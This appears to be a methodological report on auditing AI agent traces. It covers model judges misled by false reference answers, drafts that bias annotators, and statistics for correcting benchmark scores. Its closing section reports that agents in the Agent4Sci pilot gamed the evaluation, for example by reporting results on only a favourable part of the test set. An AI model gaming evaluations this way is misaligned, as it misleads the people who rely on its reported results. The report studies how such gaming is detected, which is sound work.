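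One of the two concerned a physical model of a violin. The question asked, among other things, whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The AI model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity from frequency. The answer is still correct, because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency.

Two lucky answers in 154 is a much lower rate than the roughly one in ten that Mang and colleagues found for a small mathematics model. The physics figure may be a little low because the researchers had the reference answers while they settled the labels, which they acknowledge could make subtle errors behind correct answers easier to miss.

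### What the reference answer adds for a model judge

Eight model judges, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, read the traces and reported whether each contained an error and, if so, where the first one was. The researchers varied what else the judges saw. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed traces that a judge flags and the share of clean traces that it passes, so guessing gives 0.5.

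| What the judge sees besides the problem and the trace | Balanced accuracy | First errors located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| The reference answer, described as unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| The reference answer, described as known to be correct | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Its own blind verdict, then the reference answer | 0.783 | 41.8% |

The large rise from 0.637 to 0.796 doesn't necessarily mean that the checker got better at finding errors in the reasoning. A program that flagged every trace whose final answer differed from the reference, without reading the steps, would score 0.888. It would catch all 83 wrong answers and pass all 130 clean traces, but miss all 24 hidden errors.

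The judges' gains followed the same pattern. When they knew the correct answer, the share of wrong-answer traces they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 traces that reached the correct answer but contained an error, the share flagged fell from about 52% to about 44%. With so few traces, that drop could be chance (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3), but the results show no sign of a benefit. The prompt had warned the judges that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

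When the judges knew the answer, they left fewer flawed traces unflagged (17% instead of 38%) but placed more flags after the true first error (35% instead of 21%). They may have been working backwards from the wrong conclusion, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

### The same traces with a false reference answer

The researchers then left the traces unchanged and altered only the answer that the prompt described as correct. Seven of the judges took part.

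Judges checked 82 traces with wrong answers, and the prompt gave each trace's own wrong answer as the reference. They flagged a share of traces 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact first error without seeing a reference. The judges passed 2 of those cases when the prompt included the true answer and 98 when it included the false one.

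When the judge checked 50 error-free traces with another model's wrong answer in the prompt, the share it flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, it blamed a specific step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion, although the reasoning had no errors.

Better judges were no less vulnerable to false reference answers. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed traces when it saw no reference answer, and 19% when it saw a false one that matched the traces' conclusions.

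Of the 99 reference answers, 16 were faulty as published, but a judge could reasonably trust them because its instructions described them as known to be correct. It could then pass an agent that happened to reach a faulty answer through bad reasoning, or find a nonexistent error in a sound solution that contradicted one.

Models that judge agents' tool calls have a similar weakness. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models judge the values that agents pass to tools, such as the ID of a hire car. In one case, all four judges rejected a correct ID that the agent had taken from an earlier search result. The judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of that result, and the ID came later.

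In a controlled test on 257 cases, the same four judges nearly always scored the correct value above wrong ones when they could see where the correct value came from. When that source was cut off and a wrong value remained visible, they did no better than chance. Ma and colleagues fixed this by having a separate model read the full history, without seeing the agent's value, and write down the value it expected and its source. Given that note, the judges again ranked the values almost perfectly.

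Judges don't always follow the reference, though. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to short factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 models to mark strictly against the reference they were given. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy by that standard fell from about 99% to 50% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and to 77% when it was a plausible one. The judges often relied on prior knowledge instead of the reference. GPT-5 mostly followed the instructions and lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

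These results are compatible with the physics study. A judge can recognise an absurd reference answer when it knows the fact well. On very hard physics questions it seldom has a confident answer of its own, and the false references looked plausible because each was an answer some model had reached.

### What carries over to people

None of these experiments tested people. Physicists helped label the physics traces, but nobody compared their work with and without the reference answer. People might resist a false reference better or worse than the models did, so we can't assume the effects would be the same size for people.

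If the agent's answer and the reference answer are both correct, no checker can find a false step in the reasoning by comparing them, so the checker has to read the steps.

Beesetty's study also provides some direct evidence that people follow a faulty reference, as the native speakers did with the mistranslated puppy problem.

Withholding the reference has a drawback, however, since even the clinicians in FindTheFlaws often disagreed with the answer key when they worked without it. A checker may therefore need the reference to mark the answer, but can look for errors in the reasoning without it.

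### Editing a model's draft

A drafted label influences a checker more directly than a reference answer, because it is already a proposed verdict. *Failure as a Process* used such drafts to label 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents, totaling more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and quoted evidence for them. For every failed run, two people then independently read the whole trace, checked the evidence and set the final labels.

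These labels included the step with the decisive error, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the step with the first visible sign of trouble. Cohen's kappa between the two people was 0.83 for the cause of the failure and at least 0.94 for the three steps.

That agreement is remarkably high. The students who labelled much longer runs for LongRCA Bench chose the same step in only 40% of pairs. Part of the difference arises because half of the failed runs here had 27 steps or fewer, and the kappas for the steps were weighted to give credit for near misses. The shared draft could also explain part of it. The study doesn't report how often the annotators changed the draft, or how well they agreed without one.

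Seeing a model's draft could make reviewers agree more often without making them any better at finding errors, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two reviewers working alone choose the same step in 40% of traces, and each would also choose the draft's step in 40%. If both see the draft and each accepts it without real checking in 70% of traces, they both accept it, and so agree, in 49%. In the other 51%, at least one of them judges independently, and they agree 40% of the time. Overall agreement rises to 69%, which includes traces where both accept a wrong draft and so agree on the wrong step.

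*TRAJDEBUG* gave its annotators three drafts per trace, from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, along with details such as which software tests had failed. The shared drafts may have raised the annotators' agreement on the critical step.

The study's kappa of 0.67 for coding runs also leaves out the hardest cases. Three annotators labelled 110 of these runs, but the team kept only the 86 on which at least two of them chose the same step. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on those 86. No two annotators agreed on any of the other 24, so pairwise agreement across all 110 was about 52%.

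The team checked for undue influence by comparing each model's draft with the final label. The match rate ranged from 31% to 77%, depending on the model and the type of run, so no single model determined the labels. But the annotators had three drafts to choose from, and the paper doesn't report how often the final label matched at least one of them. Choosing from the same drafts could also raise agreement between annotators. On a run of 120 steps, two people picking at random among three different drafted steps would agree a third of the time, compared with less than 1% if they picked among all the steps.

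In a pilot for the same paper, three annotators marked every error in 50 traces, apparently without drafts, and their kappa was 0.54. Finding every error is a different task from finding the critical one, so we can't attribute the whole gap in kappa to the drafts.

### An experiment on people who saw suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, directly measured how a model's drafts affect people. They had 410 crowdworkers assign themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw GPT-4's suggested labels and others saw none.

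Five people who saw no suggestions unanimously chose 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When the interface had already highlighted those labels, five people unanimously chose 38% of them. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who saw its suggestions as text.

Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous task, and crowdworkers may be easier to sway than specialists. An expert looking for a false step in a derivation has firmer grounds for rejecting a bad suggestion. The result is still a good reason not to grade a model against labels it helped write.

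This problem could affect TRAJDEBUG, which tested the three models that drafted its labels against the finished labels. These models showed no clear advantage, scoring between 41.5% and 52.5% on the customer-service runs, while four other models scored between 42.8% and 48.3%. The paper's own method used a model that had not drafted any of the labels.

### How much time a draft saves

*Failure as a Process* justifies its use of model drafts by calling fully manual labelling "prohibitively expensive". Reading 63,000 steps once would take 525 hours at an assumed 30 seconds a step, and a second reader would double that.

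The evidence on time saved is limited and mixed. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labelled the emotions in short texts. Without the model's labels, agreement was only slightly lower, but the work took about 50% longer. Schroeder and colleagues found no saving. Their annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although some of the extra time went on a question about how useful the suggestions were.

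Neither experiment used agent traces. A draft could save more time on traces by pointing to the right step among hundreds. If reading without one took 50% longer, as it did with the short texts, a draft would reduce the 525 hours to 350. But a reviewer who checks a draft properly still has to look for earlier errors that it missed, which means reading most of the trace.

For a very large set of traces, drafts are probably worth the risk if people also label a random part of the set without seeing any drafts. Comparing agreement on the two parts would show how much of the agreement comes from the drafts.

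### Dividing the work between people and models

Models can also help decide which traces people should read. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* to label 3,872 traces of models reasoning about audio clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus each labelled every step. The researchers chose models from different companies because similar models are more likely to make the same mistakes.

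The amount of human work then depended on how far the two models disagreed:

- If they agreed on every step, the trace went into a pool from which two people checked a random 200.
- If they disagreed slightly, two people labelled the trace and a third settled any dispute. The researchers discarded the trace if all three people gave different labels.
- If they disagreed a lot, someone first checked that the trace was usable, and it then went through the same process.

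This directs human time to the labels it is most likely to change. It is weakest on the first group, because two models can agree and both be wrong, as may have happened in Dong and colleagues' audit of computer-use agents.

The spot check was meant to guard against this. The two people agreed with each other on more than 95% of error positions and more than 85% of error types, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the models' shared labels are reliable. But these figures don't measure how often the people rejected a label on which both models had agreed, which would be more useful to know.

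The physics study used its models in a way that was safer for measuring reliability. The physicists and the model debate produced separate labels, and the adjudicator compared them without knowing their source. The physicists and the models chose the same step only about half the time, so a physicist shown the models' label first would often have begun with a step that an unaided physicist wouldn't have chosen.

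### Judging blind first, then seeing the answer

A checker can judge independently and still get help if the help comes afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels speakers' traits in several languages, shows annotators the model's output only after they have made an initial judgement. The output could still help them notice details they had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which the model had correctly linked to the label "vegetarian".

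The physics study tested the same order on its model judges (last row of the table above). Judges that committed to a verdict before seeing the answer located 41.8% of first errors exactly, compared with 37.9% for judges that had the answer from the start. They also flagged about 49% of the hidden errors, compared with 44%. Both differences are small, and they were measured on models, not human checkers.

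Seeing the answer still did some harm. Compared with only being asked to reconsider, it led the judges to correctly withdraw an extra 41% of their flags on clean traces, but also to wrongly withdraw an extra 19% of their flags on hidden errors. A team should therefore keep the blind verdict even after the checker revises it.

For people checking agent traces, a sensible order of work is:

1. Read the task and the trace without the reference answer, the recorded score or any draft. Record whether the reasoning supports the answer, and the first false step if there is one.
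2. Look at the reference answer and mark the agent's answer. If they differ, consider whether the reference is wrong.
3. Look at the model's draft and go back to the trace wherever it disagrees with the first verdict.
4. Record any change and the reason for it as a second verdict, without overwriting the first.

The batch should mix passes and failures in random order. If a checker knows that it contains only passes, they know before reading a trace that the scorer accepted its answer.

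Blind reading matters most for runs that passed, where the reference answer can't expose a faulty step. To find out why a run failed, an engineer may reasonably start from the failing test and work backwards. When a team reports how well its checkers agree, it should use their verdicts from the first, blind step, because after that they have all seen the same reference answer and draft.

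## How many traces should be checked, and how should the result change the score?

Checkers' verdicts on a sample of traces can expose faults in a benchmark. If the sample was random, the verdicts can also be used to estimate the score the agent would have received if someone had checked every trace.

### Sampling passes and failures

Checking only failures can raise a score but not lower it, since the only possible correction is from fail to pass, and the reverse is true of checking only passes. Many audits cover just one side. Dong and colleagues checked only failures in their audit of computer-use agents, while two annotators for *Hippo* (2026), a paper on agents that improve from their own past runs, read 200 traces that the scorer had accepted. Either kind of audit can show that a scorer makes mistakes, but neither is enough to correct a score.

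To correct a score, a team should draw one random sample from the passes and another from the failures. It can also split the traces by answer type, since a scorer that scores file names well may score formulas poorly. If the agent ran each task several times, it is better to sample tasks and read one run of each, because a wrong reference answer affects every run of a task.

Checking traces that look odd is a good way to find faults, but the share of faulty traces in such a sample is a poor guide to the share in the rest. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest reading runs that came close to a step limit or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found supported faults in 0% to 67% of the traces it audited on each of 15 benchmarks. It warns that five of its subsets were chosen because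 they looked suspicious, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole benchmark.

A team can read extra suspicious traces and still estimate the overall fault rate if it weights each trace it reads by the number of traces it represents. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) did this with model-based scanners in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, aiming to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged traces per benchmark. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 traces, and people find faults in 15 of the 25 flagged traces they read and 1 of the 25 unflagged traces. Each flagged trace they read represents 4 traces and each unflagged one represents 36, so the estimated fault rate is (15 × 4 + 1 × 36)/1,000, or 9.6%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 16/50, or 32%.

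### The corrected score

A run that deserves to pass is either a recorded pass that reviewers would uphold or a recorded failure that they would overturn. Let *P* be the recorded pass rate, *u* the share of checked passes that reviewers uphold and *v* the share of checked failures that they overturn. Then

corrected score = P × u + (1 − P) × v.

Suppose an agent passes 60% of 400 tasks, and reviewers check 50 of the passes and 100 of the failures:

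| | Passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | 240 | 160 |
| Traces checked | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong verdicts found | 4 (8%) | 15 (15%) |
| Estimated wrong verdicts in all | 19 | 24 |

The corrected score is 0.60 × 0.92 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.612, or 61.2%. Checking only the failures would have given 66%, and checking only the passes would have given 55.2%.

The total rises by only 1.2 points, although about 43 of the 400 verdicts are wrong, because the errors nearly cancel. That is fine for someone who only needs the total, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know which tasks the agent can do, or a reader comparing reasoning tasks with tool-heavy ones, because the wrong passes may be mostly in one group and the wrong failures in the other. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real case in which a model judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in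 the other, and the measured rate moved by only 4 points.

With *n*₁ passes and *n*₂ failures checked, the variance of the corrected score is

P²u(1 − u)/n₁ + (1 − P)²v(1 − v)/n₂.

In the example, this gives a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% margin of 5.3 points either way. That margin is slightly too wide for these 400 tasks, because the reviewers read more than a third of the traces and have to estimate only the rest. Multiplying each term by the share of traces left unread reduces the margin to 4.4 points. The audit therefore leaves about 5 points of uncertainty, so 61.2% is not clearly different from 60%. If the 400 tasks are a sample of the work that matters, the margin grows to about 6.5 points.

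### How many traces are enough

Splitting the 150 checks into about 80 passes and 70 failures, instead of 50 and 100, would have cut the margin from 4.4 points to 3.8. In the most efficient split, the number of checks in each group is proportional to the group's size times √(e(1 − e)), where *e* is the group's share of wrong verdicts.

The next table uses the best split and the same error rates. The last column assumes a separate audit of each agent.

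| Traces read per agent, of 400 | Margin for one agent's score | Margin for the gap between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.9 points | 11.2 points |
| 100 | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 150 | 3.8 points | 5.4 points |
| 200 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 300 | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |

An audit of 100 or 150 traces can show that a score is badly wrong, but it can't show which of two agents is ahead when their scores are two points apart. For that, the team would have to read nearly every trace, or fix the scorer and rerun it on all the saved outputs. Fixing the scorer is usually the better use of time, and the audited traces show what to fix.

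### What a clean sample rules out

If a share *e* of the traces contains an error, the chance that *n* random traces are all clean is (1 − e)ⁿ. For 30 traces, that chance is 5% when *e* is 9.5%, so reviewers who find nothing wrong in 30 traces still can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%. Using the same 5% threshold, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample is about 3/*n*.

This assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only a share *d* of them, then *e* × *d* replaces *e* in the formula, and the sample has to be larger:

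| Error rate to rule out | Reader catches all errors | Reader catches 80% | Reader catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 clean traces | 36 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

Mohl and colleagues arrive at about the same figures for a 5% limit: 75 traces for a human reader who catches 80% of violations and 120 for a scanner that catches 50%. To estimate the violation rate instead of just showing that it is below a limit, they recommend checking about 200 traces, which gives a margin of error of less than 5 percentage points if the true rate is below 10%.

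### When the reviewers make mistakes

The corrected score treats the reviewers' verdicts as true, but reviewers miss errors and overturn correct verdicts. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) shows how to adjust for the test's errors.

Suppose reviewers overturn a share *d* of the wrong verdicts and a share *b* of the right ones. If *e* is the true share of wrong verdicts, the share they overturn is f = de + b(1 − e). Solving for *e* gives

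e = (f − b)/(d − b).

Epidemiologists call *d* the test's sensitivity and 1 − *b* its specificity. If *d* is 80% and *b* is 5%, the 8% of passes that reviewers rejected implies a true error rate of 4%, and the 15% of failures that they overturned implies 13.3%. The corrected score is then 62.9% instead of 61.2%. Three in five of the rejected passes would have been sound, because sound passes so outnumber bad ones that a 5% false alarm rate produces more rejections than the real errors do.

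*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. In a study of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Adjusting for the test's sensitivity of 0.941 and specificity of 0.969 lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which researchers had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

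The formula can also give impossible answers. If reviewers in the example had rejected only 2% of the passes, the estimated error rate would be −4%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four adjusted rates for one catalogue were negative because only three labels were available to estimate the specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative values to zero, but this can hide a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong.

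Few benchmark teams know their reviewers' error rates. Mohl and colleagues calculate that measuring a scanner's detection rate of 85% to within 8.5 points takes about 100 confirmed violations. If one trace in ten has a violation, someone has to read about 1,000 traces to find that many. It is more practical to repeat the score calculation with a range of plausible error rates, as Edwards and colleagues describe. In the example, moving *b* from 0 to 5% changes the score by about 1.4 points, so the result doesn't depend too heavily on the reviewers' accuracy.

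### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Reading traces takes people a lot of time, so a team may have a model judge label all of them and people label a few. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) give a way to combine the two sets of labels. The estimate is the model's average label over the large set, plus the average of the human label minus the model label on the traces that both have read. They trace this method back to the "difference estimator" in survey sampling.

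Suppose a model judge checks 2,000 traces and approves the reasoning in 70%. People then check another 200 random traces and approve 63%, while the judge approves 72% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate is 9 points too high on that sample, so subtracting 9 points from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 61%.

The precision depends on how often the model judge and the people disagree. If they disagree on 30 of the 200 traces, the margin is 5.6 points, compared with 6.7 for the human labels alone. Reading about 86 more traces by hand would reduce the margin by the same amount. If they disagree on 60, the margin is 7.8 points, so the team would have done better to use only the human labels.

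*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and the data determine the best value in between. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the method to model evaluation and points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

The method works for the mean of any score, not just pass or fail, so it suits a mixed benchmark. A team can use it for F1 or for errors on estimates by having people rescore a random sample of the answers.

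Rogan and Gladen's formula can also correct a model judge's score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then adjust its raw score. This beats averaging the human labels only if the judge is accurate enough. By their condition, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers needs an accuracy of at least 85%, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better, was accurate enough. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds *PPI++* more efficient than this correction for yes-or-no labels.

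### Why each agent needs its own audit

The figures from one agent's audit, *u* for upheld passes and *v* for overturned failures, don't carry over to other agents, even when the scorer makes errors at the same rates. In the worked example, the scorer accepts about 90% of correct runs and 12% of wrong ones. Suppose a second agent gets 90% of the tasks right and is scored with the same error rates. Its recorded pass rate would be 82.4%. Applying the first agent's *u* and *v* would lower that to 78.5%, further from the true 90%, because a stronger agent has fewer undeserved passes and far more undeserved failures.

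Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan and Gladen's formula avoids this problem because it uses the scorer's separate error rates for right and wrong answers. The formula would recover the 90%. But it works only if those error rates are the same for both agents, and they may not be.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting a judge's scores made the error larger. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro test, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a Mistral Large judge put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened the estimated gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's, and the shared correction magnified the difference.

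With *PPI++* and separate human labels for each model, Gemma led by 14.9 points. The direction is right but the lead is still too large, so a correction can't fully make up for a poor judge. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's accuracy for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when that accuracy is low or varies between models.

### A protocol for checking traces

A team that plans to correct published scores could work in this order:

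1. Write down what counts as a wrong verdict. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends a written decision procedure that the team tests against human labels on traces it hasn't used before. The definitions should cover unclear cases and broken tasks. In the example, three unclear cases among the 100 checked failures could move the score by 1.2 points, depending on how the team counts them.

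2. Run a pilot on traces that won't count towards the result. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two annotators read runs in which a tool had returned a false value. They agreed on which value the agent used afterwards in 32 of 35 cases. On whether the agent had quietly replaced the false value, they agreed in only 24 of 42 (a kappa of 0.17). A pilot would expose a question like that in time to reword it. CAISI similarly looked for cases on which its model reviewers disagreed and used them to clarify its rules.

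3. Draw the sample with a recorded random seed, and hide the agent's name and the recorded verdict. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) sampled 313 of 3,042 runs this way, with at least one from every combination of model, instructions and scenario. A reviewer who knows that a trace comes from a famous model, or from a colleague's, may give it the benefit of the doubt. Blind reading before the reference answer appears helps for similar reasons.

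4. Have two people read a subset independently and a third settle the disagreements. The subset needs to be fairly large, because 3 disagreements in 30 traces are consistent with a true rate of anything from 2% to 27%. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, present a labelling tool that reports both raw agreement and kappa and lists the steps on which two annotators disagree.

5. Give every agent in the comparison the same number of checks, drawn in the same way. Two agents that both score 60% would end up at 66% and 60% if the team reviewed only one agent's failures, even if the scorer had treated them equally.

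6. Publish the original score, the corrected score and every changed verdict, with the reason for the change. Other people can then apply a stricter or looser rule without reading the traces again. CAISI also stores its human labels for later validation, and Huang and colleagues' tool records whether a person or a model gave each one.

Reading 150 traces and rereading 30 of them makes 180 readings per agent. Assuming 20 minutes per reading, which would be too low for very long runs, that is 60 hours of work. Comparing ten agents would take 600 hours, so a team would probably have to accept wider margins of error or use a model judge with a smaller human sample.

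### How Agent4Sci checked its runs

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent4Sci, a benchmark with more checking than most. It gives agents 12 hours to improve the best published machine-learning models on 20 scientific benchmarks. In a pilot, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test set. For the main experiments, the researchers hid the test data from the agents and had a separate agent compute the scores. An auditing agent read every run for misconduct and flagged none.

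They then tested the auditor. Three auditors from different companies re-examined 40 runs, half of each agent's total, and again flagged none. All three caught the gaming in the five known cases from the pilot. People reviewed 15 audit reports on clean runs and agreed with each verdict.

Some of this matches the protocol well. Every agent got the same checking effort, the auditors came from several model families, and two reviewers independently re-checked the set-up of each task. The human review was limited, though. Fifteen clean reports still allow an error rate of up to 18%. If the reviewers read only the reports and not the full logs, they could also have missed anything the auditor left out. Zhong and colleagues don't mention hiding the agents' names from the reviewers or give a figure for how well the reviewers agreed.

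Catching all five known cases is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 55%. Even at that rate, if four of the 80 runs had involved cheating, the audit would have had a 96% chance of flagging at least one. We can therefore be fairly confident that gaming was rare in the main experiments, provided that any hidden cases were as easy to spot as those in the pilot. Zhong and colleagues accept that the audit could have missed subtler behaviour, such as a self-serving reading of the task. To test for that, people who hadn't seen the auditor's verdict could read a random sample of full traces.
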